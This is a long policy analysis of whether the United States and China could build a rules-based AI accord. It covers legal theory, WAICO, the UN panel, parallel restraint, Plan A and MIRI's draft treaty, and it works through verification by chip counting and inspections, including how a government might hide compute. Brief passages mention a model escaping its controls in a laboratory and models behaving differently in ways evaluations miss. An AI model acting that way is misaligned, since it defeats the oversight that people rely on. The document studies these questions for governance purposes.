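John Dugard (2023), a South African international lawyer, thinks omissions like this are deliberate. International law consists mainly of treaties that states have accepted and customs they generally follow, but the rules-based order also includes *soft law*, such as the recommendations of conferences and standards bodies, and even rules that private groups write. Dugard thinks this looser phrase lets powerful states choose the rules, and he suggests three reasons why the United States prefers it. The United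 States has not joined several important treaties, including the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. It interprets the law on the use of force more permissively than most states do. It also does not want to hold some friends, especially Israel, to the same standards as other countries.

China makes a similar complaint. When American and Chinese officials met in Alaska in March 2021, Yang Jiechi, then China's senior diplomat, said that China upheld a UN-centred system and an order based on international law, rather than the "so-called" rules-based order of a few countries. This position suits Beijing, which has a veto in the UN Security Council and many friends in the General Assembly. But when a tribunal set up under the Law of the Sea Convention rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea in 2016, China, which had joined the convention, called the ruling null and void and ignored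 it. The United States told China to obey the ruling, although it had never joined the convention.

Dugard's criticism of who writes the rules is persuasive, but the criticism of soft law is less so. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's conditions are not a treaty, yet they have made it harder to buy what is needed to make a bomb. Much of what an AI accord would need, such as a standard way to test a model for knowledge of pathogens, would probably also begin as soft law, because engineers will have to revise it every few months.

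### Will great powers bind themselves?

In *Bound to Fail* (2019), the American political scientist John Mearsheimer predicts that the United States and China will each lead a *bounded order* and use it to compete with the other. A bounded order is a group of institutions, usually regional, that leaves out at least one great power. He also expects a thinner order that includes both countries, mainly to manage the world economy and arms control. He thinks great powers write rules to serve their own interests, and ignore or rewrite them when the rules stop serving those interests.

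The AI groups that the two governments have founded look like early versions of bounded orders, though Kazakhstan belongs to both. A US–China accord would be part of the thin order. If Mearsheimer is right, the accord could limit a danger that both governments fear, but neither would let it settle a question that mattered to their rivalry.

G. John Ikenberry, another American political scientist, is more hopeful. In *After Victory* (2001), he argues that a state that has just won a great war has reason to accept limits on its power, because ruling by force takes a lot of resources and the state knows its advantage will shrink. By binding itself to institutions, it can win the willing cooperation of weaker states and lock in rules that will still serve it later. The weaker states accept because the institutions make it less likely that the leader will dominate or abandon them. His main example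 is the United States after 1945, which gave its allies regular ways to influence its decisions.

On this reasoning, a lead in AI is a reason for Washington to accept limits soon, while it still has the most influence over their terms. But Ikenberry also thinks such bargains are easier among democracies, because their open politics let others see whether they are keeping their promises. His theory therefore explains America's relations with Canada or Germany better than it explains a deal with China, which is neither a democracy nor a follower of the United States.

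Some of America's partners now doubt that its self-restraint will last. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in April 2025 that the era of rules-based globalisation was over. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the world was going through "a rupture, not a transition". He admitted that countries like his had always known the story of the rules-based order was partly false, because the strongest countries exempted themselves when it suited them. Dugard and Mearsheimer make a similar argument. But Carney also thought that Canada had benefited from the old order, and he urged middle powers to build new coalitions, which would need their own rules.

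Malcolm Jorgensen, a legal scholar, studies how shifts in regional power could restructure international law. A further difficulty with an order divided into regions is that each side could interpret the same rule differently. Washington and Beijing might both sign a rule that "humans must control AI", for example, and then develop different practices for what control requires. Each could believe that it was keeping the rule and the other was not.

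### Hart's distinction

The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart offers a more precise way to ask whether an arrangement is based on rules. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he separates *primary rules*, which tell people what they must or must not do, from *secondary rules*, which deal with the primary rules themselves. "Notify the other government before any training run above 10²⁶ operations" is a primary rule. Hart describes three kinds of secondary rule:

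- A *rule of recognition* identifies which rules count. An accord might count only texts that both governments have published, so that a remark in a television interview would create no obligation.
- *Rules of change* set out how to add, amend or repeal a rule. An accord might require a joint commission to review the training limit every January.
- *Rules of adjudication* settle who decides whether someone has broken a rule, and how. An accord might send a dispute about whether two training runs were really one to a panel of engineers.

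Hart thought a small, close-knit community could live with primary rules alone. In any other community, he thought, people would be unsure what the rules were, the rules would not keep up with events, and arguments over breaches would never end. The US–China understandings already have the first problem, since Bessent gave three versions of the Shenzhen commitment in one interview. A fixed limit on training runs would soon have the second, because better algorithms weaken it every year.

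Hart also applied his theory to international law, which he found consisted mostly of primary rules, with no legislature, no courts that states must obey and no organised punishment. He still thought it could bind states, because a person can have an obligation without facing a threat, and states do treat the rules as reasons when they justify their own conduct and criticise others. Organised punishment works better inside a country, he explained, because individuals are roughly equal in strength, so those who keep the law can usually overpower those who break it. States are too unequal for anyone to count on this, and attacking a strong one may do more harm than the breach did. Anyone who wanted to punish the United States or China would face this problem.

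### Four tests

A reasonable set of tests for an AI order would be these:

1. Are the rules public and general?
2. Do they bind the governments that made them?
3. Is there an agreed way to settle disputes and amend the rules?
4. Do the people and countries affected have a say?

Only the third comes directly from Hart. The first two follow from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller's argument in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that rules must be public and general and that officials must follow the rules they announce. The fourth is about fairness. Apartheid South Africa had a parliament, published statutes and working courts, but gave most of its people no vote. An AI order could likewise have excellent procedures even if two countries imposed it on everyone else.

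The American chip rule of November 2026 shows why the second test is needed. Washington published the rule with a precise threshold for processing performance, and can amend it by a known procedure. But the rule is aimed mainly at Chinese companies, and although Americans have to obey it, it places no limit on American AI. Beijing is therefore unlikely to regard it as a step towards a rules-based order.

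### What China has built

Xi proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and an action plan followed in July 2025. According to Just Security, an American law and policy journal, the plan came from the World AI Conference in Shanghai rather than directly from the government, and it shows where Chinese policy is heading more than it gives instructions. The journal also says the plan presents China as a champion of multilateral cooperation, in contrast to American export controls.

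The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is more concrete, because it has a treaty. China's legislature approved the treaty on 6 November 2026, according to the text of its decision. Three days later, according to Xinhua, Guo said China was the first country to ratify it. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, reviews the treaty's articles. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. It is meant to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, train officials, and coordinate rules and technical standards. Any state may apply to join, and a member may leave after giving a year's notice.

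WAICO's council tries to decide by consensus. If it fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, provided that two-thirds of all members attend. If all 38 signatories ratify the treaty, a meeting will need 26 members, and 18 of those could then outvote the rest, China included. (Magliveras worries that a single country could take decisions when the treaty enters into force with only three members. By the treaty's own rule it would take two, since one vote out of two is not two-thirds.)

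So Beijing has accepted a body in which it could lose a vote, which Mearsheimer's theory would not predict. But the risk to Beijing is small. WAICO has a council and a secretariat but no court, and the treaty leaves out military AI. China is also the host and by far the strongest AI power among the members, so few of them will want to vote against it. A proposal on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, would have given WAICO authority to harmonise safety standards and to monitor. Under the much weaker treaty, members are only asked to coordinate their rules and share good practice.

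WAICO also fits awkwardly with China's demand that the UN be at the centre. Caixin Global (2026) describes it as an independent body outside the UN system. China replies, in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), that WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and the organization's treaty also calls for convergence with the UN's work. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the launch and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. But he added that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries" or companies, which also applies to a US–China accord.

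### The UN's panel and dialogue

The General Assembly set up two bodies in August 2025 through Resolution 79/325. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly assessment of AI's capabilities and risks. The panel may inform policy but not prescribe it, and military AI is outside its remit. In its preliminary report, from July 2026, the panel promises an analysis that leans towards neither optimism nor pessimism. The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and researchers, first held in July 2026.

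Neither body can make rules. Magliveras thinks they cannot lead to binding law on AI, and he knows of no discussion at the UN about a treaty to regulate it. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, are more positive about the UN's role and consider the choice of Guterres's successor critical. A new Secretary-General could draw attention to AI but could not bind Washington or Beijing.

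The panel could still help a bilateral accord, which is more likely to hold if both governments see the same danger. Forty scientists from many countries are more credible on that danger than either government's own experts.

### Washington's refusal

The United States supported UN work on AI before becoming hostile to it. In March 2024 it led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which China co-sponsored, and four months later it co-sponsored a resolution led by China. The Assembly adopted both without a vote.

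This changed under Trump. Marco Rubio, now Secretary of State, told senators in January 2025 that the post-war order was "not just obsolete" but had become a weapon against the United States. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that Washington totally rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 in favour of the panel's members, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

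American critics see China's diplomacy at the UN as a threat, and *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) calls it an offensive. Critics can reasonably worry that a global regulator would be slow, or that governments that censor their own citizens would help run it. But those worries are a poor reason to vote against a panel that can only publish its findings. If Washington stays away, it also leaves Beijing to define what "global rules" means.

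### Four arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Public and general? | Binds its makers? | Way to settle disputes and amend? | A say for those affected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two private understandings | No | Only while each side chooses | No | No |
| Published accord with a joint commission | Yes, for two countries | Yes | Partly; both must agree | No |
| Bilateral core that others may join | Yes | Yes, unless the core exempts itself | Partly; the core probably keeps a veto | Some, mostly after the text is written |
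| UN-centred regime | Yes | On paper; vetoes protect the strongest | Yes, but courts need consent | The most, for governments |

The two governments could reach private understandings, with each telling the other what it will refrain from doing. Such promises can work. To end the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, President John F. Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, and they were gone within six months. But this was not a rules-based order, because Turkey was not asked and the public did not learn of the promise for years. The promise also covered a single act that was soon over, whereas a secret promise about how to develop AI would have to last for years, and later officials might not know exactly what had been promised.

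**A published accord with a joint commission** would resemble the ABM Treaty. Other countries could read the rules and point out breaches, and the commission could interpret and update them. The accord would bind both governments equally if it limited "any training run" above a certain size rather than the runs of named companies. But each side could block any finding or amendment. Third countries would have no say, even where the accord changed what they could buy.

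**A bilateral core that others may join.** The best precedent is probably the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain wrote it in less than two weeks of final talks, and more than 100 countries signed it within months. Any amendment needed a majority that included all three founders, so the newcomers had less power. In 1991 many members tried to extend the ban to underground tests, but the United States and Britain opposed this and the treaty did not change. China had refused to join, and it tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere in 1964.

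An AI accord could improve on this by letting newcomers vote on technical standards while the two founders kept a veto over limits on their own models. The founders could also publish a draft and wait six months for comments before signing. This would give Malaysia and Kazakhstan some influence without slowing the process much.

A **UN-centred regime** could include every government from the beginning, but it would be slow to set up. Governments negotiated the Law of the Sea Convention from 1973 to 1982, and it entered into force only in 1994, without the United States. If a treaty on frontier models also took 21 years, the models it was written for would be long out of date.

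The UN system also binds powerful states less than its supporters suggest. The United States and China can each veto any Security Council action against themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers admit inspectors only where they choose to. Under the UN-centred AI order that China asks for, nobody could enforce a decision against China or the United States, so Washington's fear of losing control to the UN looks exaggerated.

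### Can there be rules without a judge?

Some legal thinkers would say that an AI order is not rules-based if each side judges its own case. Each will tend to read the rules in its own favour, and the stronger side's reading will usually prevail. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen argued in *Peace through Law* (1944) that a court with compulsory jurisdiction should come before any world government or police force, because rules mean little until a neutral body can decide who broke them.

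The ABM Treaty supports this worry. In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced that a new reading of the treaty allowed it to develop and test space-based defences that officials had until then considered banned. Moscow objected, but no court could decide who was right. The main obstacle was the US Senate, where Sam Nunn studied the negotiating record and found the new reading unjustified. Congress withheld money for tests that the older reading prohibited, and in 1993 the Clinton administration returned to that reading. American institutions thus did some of what a court would have done, but an accord on AI could not rely on China's legislature to do the same.

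Others would answer yes, and Hart's view of international law supports them. Most states follow most rules most of the time without a judge, and they appeal to the rules when they argue about breaches. Some sports work this way. In ultimate, a team game played with a flying disc, players call their own fouls, even at world championships. If the other player disputes the call, the disc usually goes back to the thrower and play resumes under a rule agreed in advance, without anyone deciding who was right.

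An AI accord could contain a similar default, under which a company would pause a disputed training run until engineers from both countries had looked at the evidence. A false call in ultimate delays play by a few seconds, but a false accusation could delay an AI company by weeks, and a government might make one for that reason. The accord would have to limit how many accusations each side could make in a year.

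A judge would also solve less than Kelsen hoped, because it cannot bind the strongest parties if they can ignore it or stop it from hearing cases. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it there, and the People's Republic of China has not accepted that jurisdiction since it took over China's UN seat. The World Trade Organization did have judges with compulsory jurisdiction, but the United States blocked new appointments to its appeals body until the body could no longer hear cases at the end of 2019.

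In the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, India and Pakistan agreed to send technical disputes about dams to a neutral expert. In 2007 one such expert, the Swiss engineer Raymond Lafitte, upheld some of Pakistan's objections to India's Baglihar dam and rejected others, and both governments accepted his ruling. Washington and Beijing could let an expert from a third country decide narrow questions of fact, such as how many operations a training run used, while deciding for themselves how to respond. An expert's ruling would make it harder for either government to deny a breach, but it would not protect the accord from a wider quarrel. India suspended the Indus treaty in April 2025 after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, an attack it blamed on Pakistan.

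## Which AI commitments could be kept under such an accord?

The United States and China could probably keep some AI commitments for decades but might struggle to keep others for even a year, depending mostly on how much a government would gain by cheating and how soon the other side would find out.

The gain from cheating often matters more than how quickly the other side reacts, so a rule that governments have little reason to break can hold up better under poor monitoring than a tempting rule does under good monitoring. Take the earlier payoffs, where a year is worth 3 to a government if both sides comply and 1 if both race, and let d again be the weight it gives to next year. Suppose cheating is worth 3.5 a year on a minor rule and 9 on a major one. A government will keep the minor rule if its d is at least 0.67, even if the other side takes four years to react. It will keep the major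 rule only if its d is at least 0.75, even if the other side reacts within a year.

The table lists the commitments from easiest to hardest to keep. The order is a judgement and assumes that both governments have already signed.

| Rank | Commitment | Gain from cheating | When would the other side know? | Main reason for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humans decide on any use of nuclear weapons | Very small | Perhaps never | Leaders want to keep this power themselves |
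| 2 | Keep dangerous models from terrorists and criminals | Small; lower costs and faster releases | Days or weeks for public models; perhaps never for a stolen one | An attack could hit either country |
| 3 | Report AI incidents | Small to moderate; avoids embarrassment | Days if the harm crosses a border; perhaps never if it stays in a laboratory | Both want warnings, but neither likes to admit a failure |
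| 4 | Test models before release | Moderate; saves weeks in a close race | Weeks for public models; perhaps never for internal ones | Each side can test the other's public models |
| 5 | Limit open-weight releases | Large, especially for China | The same day | Discovery is quick, but nobody can recall the model |
| 6 | Cap training compute | Large, and growing every year | Months with inspections; perhaps years without | Inspectors can count chips, but the prize is tempting |
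| 7 | Ban AI that improves itself | Possibly decisive | Perhaps only when it is too late | The work is easy to hide and hard to define |

### Promises that both sides mostly want to keep

Human control over nuclear weapons is the commitment most likely to be kept, even though neither side can verify it. A president who let a computer start a nuclear war would give up the most important power of the office. But a government that expects to lose its missiles within minutes has a reason to automate its response. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, in the 1980s so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies, in which military researchers worry that American AI could help the United States find and strike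 China's missiles. The commitment is therefore safest while both governments believe that enough of their missiles would survive an attack.

Keeping dangerous models from terrorists takes developers some time and money, but no government gains much by letting them skip the work. American testers can test a public Chinese model within days, and Chinese testers can do the same with any American model they have access to. Poor security is harder to detect, because if criminals steal a model from a careless laboratory, the other government may learn of it only when someone uses the model in an attack.

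Each government will probably report incidents more reliably when the other would find out anyway. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American hospital's computers, the Americans would notice, so Beijing would gain little by keeping quiet. But if a model escaped its controls inside a laboratory and did no harm outside, its government could hide the incident and might never face any consequences. The two governments could make such reports more likely by agreeing not to penalise anyone for an incident they promptly report themselves. Similarly, American aviation authorities usually don't penalise pilots who quickly report an accidental breach of the rules.

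Developers would be more tempted to skip testing before release, because a few weeks matter in a close race. A rival can repeat some tests once the model is public, which gives a careless developer a reason to do them properly. But the rival's tests may not be enough. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns in a joint report that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Records of the original tests would therefore be useful, even if inspectors saw only a sample.

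### Promises that would cost something

A limit on open-weight releases would be among the easiest to monitor, since nobody can publish a model in secret, but getting the two governments to sign it would be difficult. The House Homeland Security Committee calls the release of open-weight models a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. Its first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative, not limiting such models everywhere. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the Trump administration also encouraged open models in its July 2025 action plan, citing their "geostrategic value". They expect Beijing to see any pressure over open models as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

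Penalties for breaking a signed limit on publishing AI models could discourage further violations, but they could not undo a release that had already happened. A government could also arrange an anonymous leak and blame hackers. A narrower rule might work better. It would let companies publish any model that had passed a test of whether it helps users make biological weapons. China would give up much less under this rule because it could keep publishing most of its models.

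Inspectors can count the chips behind a training run, but a fixed cap on training compute becomes harder to keep to every year. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the computing power behind the most notable AI models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. If that trend would have continued without the accord, a company that stayed at the cap for two years would end up using about one-seventeenth of the compute it would otherwise have used. Its government would be under more pressure to cheat, and better algorithms would also make cheating easier to hide.

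A ban on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, is the hardest to keep. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic warning of the dangers of self-improving AI while working to build it. Engineers already use AI to write code and run experiments, so a ban would have to specify how much help is too much. A government might honestly think it was complying when it wasn't. A government that broke the ban on purpose could gain a decisive advantage, and much of the work would be small experiments that no satellite can detect.

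The accord could ban large experiments instead. AI researchers, human or artificial, need chips to find out whether their ideas work at scale, so a cap on those chips would slow self-improvement without anyone having to define it. This would move the problem from the bottom row of the table to the row above, which is still difficult, but inspectors would have something to count.

### Parallel restraint

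MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, would start with promises both sides already want to keep. Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, would do the same. He calls this approach "AI safety in parallel," in which each government acts in its own interest, whatever the other does, and the two share some of what they learn.

MacCarthy and Schonander see the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons as a model. In their view, each government kept humans in control because it already thought this was a good idea, not because the other promised to do the same, and they negotiated only when and where to say so. Their short list of subjects for the AI dialogue includes hacking, help with weapons of mass destruction, and AI errors that could badly damage power grids and other infrastructure. They would leave limits on open models off the agenda, but they want experts to work together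 on making them safer, since nobody knows how to stop users from removing the safeguards.

Sharing safety methods can also help a rival build better models. Sheehan thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt a method that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, but weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability is a sensible way for officials to think about what to share.

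Parallel restraint needs no enforcement because neither side owes the other anything, but it rules out some useful trades. Suppose Washington would make companies spend six months testing any model that can run its own research, but only if Beijing did the same. Under parallel restraint, the two governments could describe their testing rules to each other but could not make one delay conditional on the other, so both might end up with one month of testing when both would have preferred six.

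Sheehan rules out such trades, and would have American officials walk away if their Chinese counterparts wanted looser chip controls in return for work on AI safety. This work involves difficult research, and he thinks a government that does it only as a concession will do it badly. His argument is convincing for research and testing, but much less so for a cap on chips, because halving the number of chips in a data centre roughly halves its computing, whether or not its government believes in the policy.

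He also thinks long conversations can show whether the other side has thought seriously about a danger. They probably can, but a government that understands a danger may still ignore its own rules. Soviet weapons scientists, for example, could no doubt have discussed the dangers of anthrax knowledgeably.

Other experts want more from the dialogue. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for agreements that constrain China's AI development and, to a modest degree, America's. The analyst Paul Triolo suggests that the governments define red lines on issues such as cyberattacks and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think it is too early for either. Sheehan would treat a binding deal as a bonus, and he admits that parallel restraint may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

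### How Plan A would work

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal in *AI 2040*, is much more ambitious. Axios' *First look* (2026) summed it up as slowing everything down, but it would still allow fast progress by most standards. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligence (in the researchers' sense) in about 2030 if nobody acts. Under Plan A, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group stresses that this is a recommendation, not a prediction.

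The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). It has five main parts:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Factories may sell only to licensed customers, and both countries send auditors.
2. They find as many of the existing chips as they can, using customer records and searches for large data centres.
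3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where each side can inspect the other's work.
4. They set a ceiling on how capable models may be and raise it together.
5. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts, and use those models to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked the results, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. No world regulator would run the plan. It is therefore a form of self-policing, with far more inspection than anything the two governments have discussed.

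| Question | Estimate |
|---|---|
| How many existing chips could the governments find? | 98.5% |
| How long would the monitoring technology take to prepare? | 1–2 years |
| What would the first monitoring hardware cost? | Less than $10 billion |
| How much would monitoring add to the cost of a new data centre? | 0.1–1% |
| How much of the world's AI computing power could China hide? | 0.1–1.4% |
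| How long would a hidden project need to gain a decisive advantage? | More than ten years |
| How likely are governments to adopt Plan A or something like it? | 5–20% |
| If they do, how likely is a total catastrophe anyway? | About 15% |

The range for China's hidden computing power is the paper's 80% confidence interval. It applies if China starts hiding chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and if the United States never gets unambiguous evidence. The middle estimate is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project later.

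At the speed assumed earlier, those chips could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in two days. The authors think such a project would still be slow because everyone else would have so much more computing power. They expect the equivalent of about 200 million H100s worldwide at the start of 2029, with about half used for AI research. In one branch of the scenario, a secret Chinese project has the equivalent of 500,000, or one two-hundredth of the amount used for research in the open.

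### Chips or ideas?

The ten-year estimate depends on the hidden project not finding or copying much better algorithms. This is a problem for Plan A, which also requires companies to publish all their AI research, because engineers at a secret site could read it too. Publication is meant to help scientists outside a company judge its risks, and *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that they cannot say in advance which information they will need.

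One proposal is to restrict research on algorithms while letting the number of chips keep growing. A hidden project can copy the open projects' ideas but not their data centres, so it falls further behind as they add chips. The disadvantage, which worries Davidson, is that the world would enter any new race with an enormous stock of computing power.

In the debate that followed the release of *AI 2040*, one person who worked on the scenario suggested the opposite approach of severely limiting the supply of chips and letting algorithms improve. He estimated that in many cases this alone could gain 15 to 30 years. It would also be less dangerous if the deal then collapsed, though each new algorithm would make hidden chips more useful. The plan's authors have acknowledged that limiting chips would be easier to enforce, which seems like a strong reason for two governments with no common enforcer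 to prefer it.

Another participant thinks that neither version is enough, because researchers might discover an algorithm that produces superintelligence on modest hardware. Such a discovery would make any agreement that relies on counting chips ineffective. He would keep the most advanced research secret, license the people who may do it, and put Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. A third participant replied that both governments would then know about any dangerous algorithm and could run it in secret. Another reader estimated that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing, which would make a breakthrough on a few chips unlikely.

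### Do the tools exist?

Plan A estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of chips, more than the roughly 95% that Koopmanschap and Barten expected outside researchers to find. Chips in China are particularly hard to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into the country by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total computing power.

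These numbers are less damaging to Plan A than they look. Governments with access to factory records and each other's data centres would know more than outside researchers. Old chips also matter less as the total grows. The 660,000 chips in Epoch AI's middle estimate would be 0.3% of the 200 million expected under Plan A in 2029, though smugglers will presumably have brought in more by then.

The monitoring devices are further from ready. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports that two groups, Ulyssean and Amodo, have built prototypes of devices that tap a data centre's network. Amodo has also built a prototype that limits how fast groups of chips can exchange data. MIRI's own experiments suggest that such limits can separate training from the everyday use of a model. The devices would still have to withstand engineers from a hostile state, who may spend years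 trying to defeat them.

Even a task as simple as wiping memory can be surprisingly hard. Inspectors may want to wipe a group of servers to make sure that no secret model is left on them. In an early test, Amodo apparently needed about 24 hours to wipe one rack and still left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. A trillion-parameter model takes up about one terabyte at one byte per parameter, so the unwiped memory could hold a hundred of them. Designers could avoid some of this problem by keeping storage drives out of the racks, but they would have to change how data centres work.

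Harack and colleagues are optimistic that governments could check many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, though some would need major investment. They estimate that preparing to check data centres would take five years, while Plan A estimates one or two. If the longer estimate is right, work that began in 2027 would finish in 2032, three years after the scenario's deal.

### Would anyone agree to it?

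Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collects the main objections to the plan, including that the United States would never do it and that China would never do it. He replies to both that anyone who believes this should work on an alternative. That is a fair demand of critics, but it doesn't make either government more likely to sign.

The scenario mainly argues that China would consent. Alexander explains that it assumes wise American leaders but requires other countries to behave believably. China accepts because it shares some of the same fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. But an American leader who expects to win would refuse one. The American president would also have to make the companies publish their research, which would help their Chinese competitors catch up. Washington would have to fear superintelligence much more than it does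 now to accept these terms.

Many people see nothing to fear. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the scenario implausible because he does not believe that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. He would put a low value on winning the race in the earlier arithmetic. A low value makes a deal easier to keep, but it also removes the main reason to agree to a demanding one.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement raised a different political problem. If American leaders believed that superintelligence was close and dangerous, they might take over AI companies instead of making a deal that left the companies in private hands. A government could still sign a deal about laboratories it owns, but inspectors would then be entering government sites, where officials guard secrets more closely.

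Ryan Greenblatt, one of the plan's authors, thinks that inspection and openness are its core and that a partial or badly executed version would still help. This is probably the most useful way to read the proposal, because counting chips and testing the monitoring devices would help with almost any later agreement, even if nobody adopted the shared ceiling or the schedule to 2040.

### A halt instead of a slowdown

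MIRI's draft treaty, published in November 2025 and since revised, would stop progress towards superintelligence until someone can show how to build it safely. People could keep using existing AI. The treaty would limit training runs to 10²⁴ operations, which a company with 1,000 H100s would reach in 29 days. It would also ban any research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify.

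A halt like the one in the MIRI draft is simpler to interpret than Plan A, because any large training run is a breach, whatever the model can do. Plan A requires officials to keep deciding how capable a model is and when to raise the ceiling.

But the draft relies on the two hardest promises in the table. Each government would have to give up large training runs and dangerous research, with no fixed date for resuming either. Scher and his colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist yet, and that new methods of building AI could make the treaty less effective.

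Plan A expresses some sympathy for a halt but predicts that it would be unstable and hard to get support for. Nate Soares, who heads MIRI, thinks that people who follow Plan A and use AI to help make superintelligence safe will probably reach the wrong answers and go ahead anyway. But he also thinks that attempting Plan A could produce enough alarming evidence to persuade leaders to stop altogether. Stopping would be easier if an inspection system already existed, so both camps have reason to want the same first steps.

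### A suspicious building under parallel restraint

Suppose American satellites photograph a new building in western China that the Chinese government has never mentioned. It has large cooling units and its own electrical substation, and analysts estimate that it draws 150 megawatts. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that could power about 107,000 H100s, enough to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 27 days.

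The analysts cannot conclude much from this, because public records often omit large data centres. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* used a dataset of more than 500 machines but estimated that it covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity.

Under parallel restraint, China has no duty to declare the site, so there is no breach. An American official could ask about it at the next meeting of the AI dialogue. Chinese officials might say that it serves a shopping company's customers, or that it is none of Washington's business. China could also refuse a visit without breaking a promise, and might do so even if the site had an innocent purpose, to keep Americans from seeing its newest equipment.

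Washington could then look for more evidence, tighten its chip controls or do nothing. American companies would probably cite the building whenever they asked for a shorter review, even though in theory they would keep testing their models as before, since their safeguards never depended on China's. A president who believed that China was about to take the lead might agree to shorten reviews, and the restraint that each side was supposed to want anyway would begin to weaken.

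*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a report that urges the United States to start preparing for possible strikes on Chinese data centres. The photographs in this example would be a terrible basis for attacking a nuclear power, but parallel restraint offers no agreed way to check a guess about the building.

### The same building under Plan A

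Plan A requires every large group of AI chips to be in a licensed data centre. An unlicensed building containing 107,000 AI chips would be a breach whether the chips were used to train a weapon or to recommend products, so the US could complain without first finding out what they were used for.

Counting chips might not have revealed the site, because it would hold only 0.05% of the 200 million chips in the scenario. That is below the low end of the authors' range for the share China could hide. Satellites and chip records therefore each cover some of the other's gaps.

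Washington would ask Beijing what the building was. The plan has no detailed timetable for disputes, but the two governments could adopt the deadlines in the MIRI draft. If China took the full five days to explain and then had 24 hours to open the site, inspectors could be inside after about a week. If a 27-day training run had begun the day Washington asked, about three-quarters of it would remain.

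The visit might resolve the matter. Inspectors could find that the building is a cryptocurrency mine, or that a provincial company failed to register its chips. In the second case, Chinese officials could fine the company, and the inspectors could record the chips and watch a crew move them to a licensed site. Self-policing handles private breaches like this well.

If China refused to admit inspectors, Washington could publish the photographs and stop shipments of new chips to China's licensed data centres until it let them in. Stopping shipments would be proportionate and easy to reverse, but it would put less pressure on China as the country came to rely on chips from its own factories. Washington could also refuse to raise the shared ceiling on models. That would show it was serious, because the ceiling holds back American companies too, but for the same reason the refusal might not last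 long.

There would be no need to rush to a harsher response. The building has about a thousandth of the computing power devoted to open research in the scenario, and the authors think even a project nearly five times as large would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. Destroying China's data centres in Canada over this one building would be absurd.

But one hidden site may be a sign of others. If satellites detect half of such buildings, they miss one, on average, for each one they find. If they detect only a quarter, they miss three, and China might have 430,000 hidden chips in total, close to the number in the scenario's secret project. Washington would have good reason to ask for wider inspections before it restored shipments. By the late 2030s, better algorithms could also make the same 107,000 chips far more dangerous than they were in 2029, and a response that took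 six months might come too late.

If the building were in Nevada, Chinese analysts would probably have an easier time at first, because local newspapers might have reported on its construction and electricity supply. Under parallel restraint, the Pentagon could say that the site was classified, and Beijing would have no right to an answer. Under Plan A, the president would have to choose between letting Chinese inspectors into an American military data centre and losing access to inspections in China. Members of Congress would publicly object to the visit, including some who had demanded one in China.
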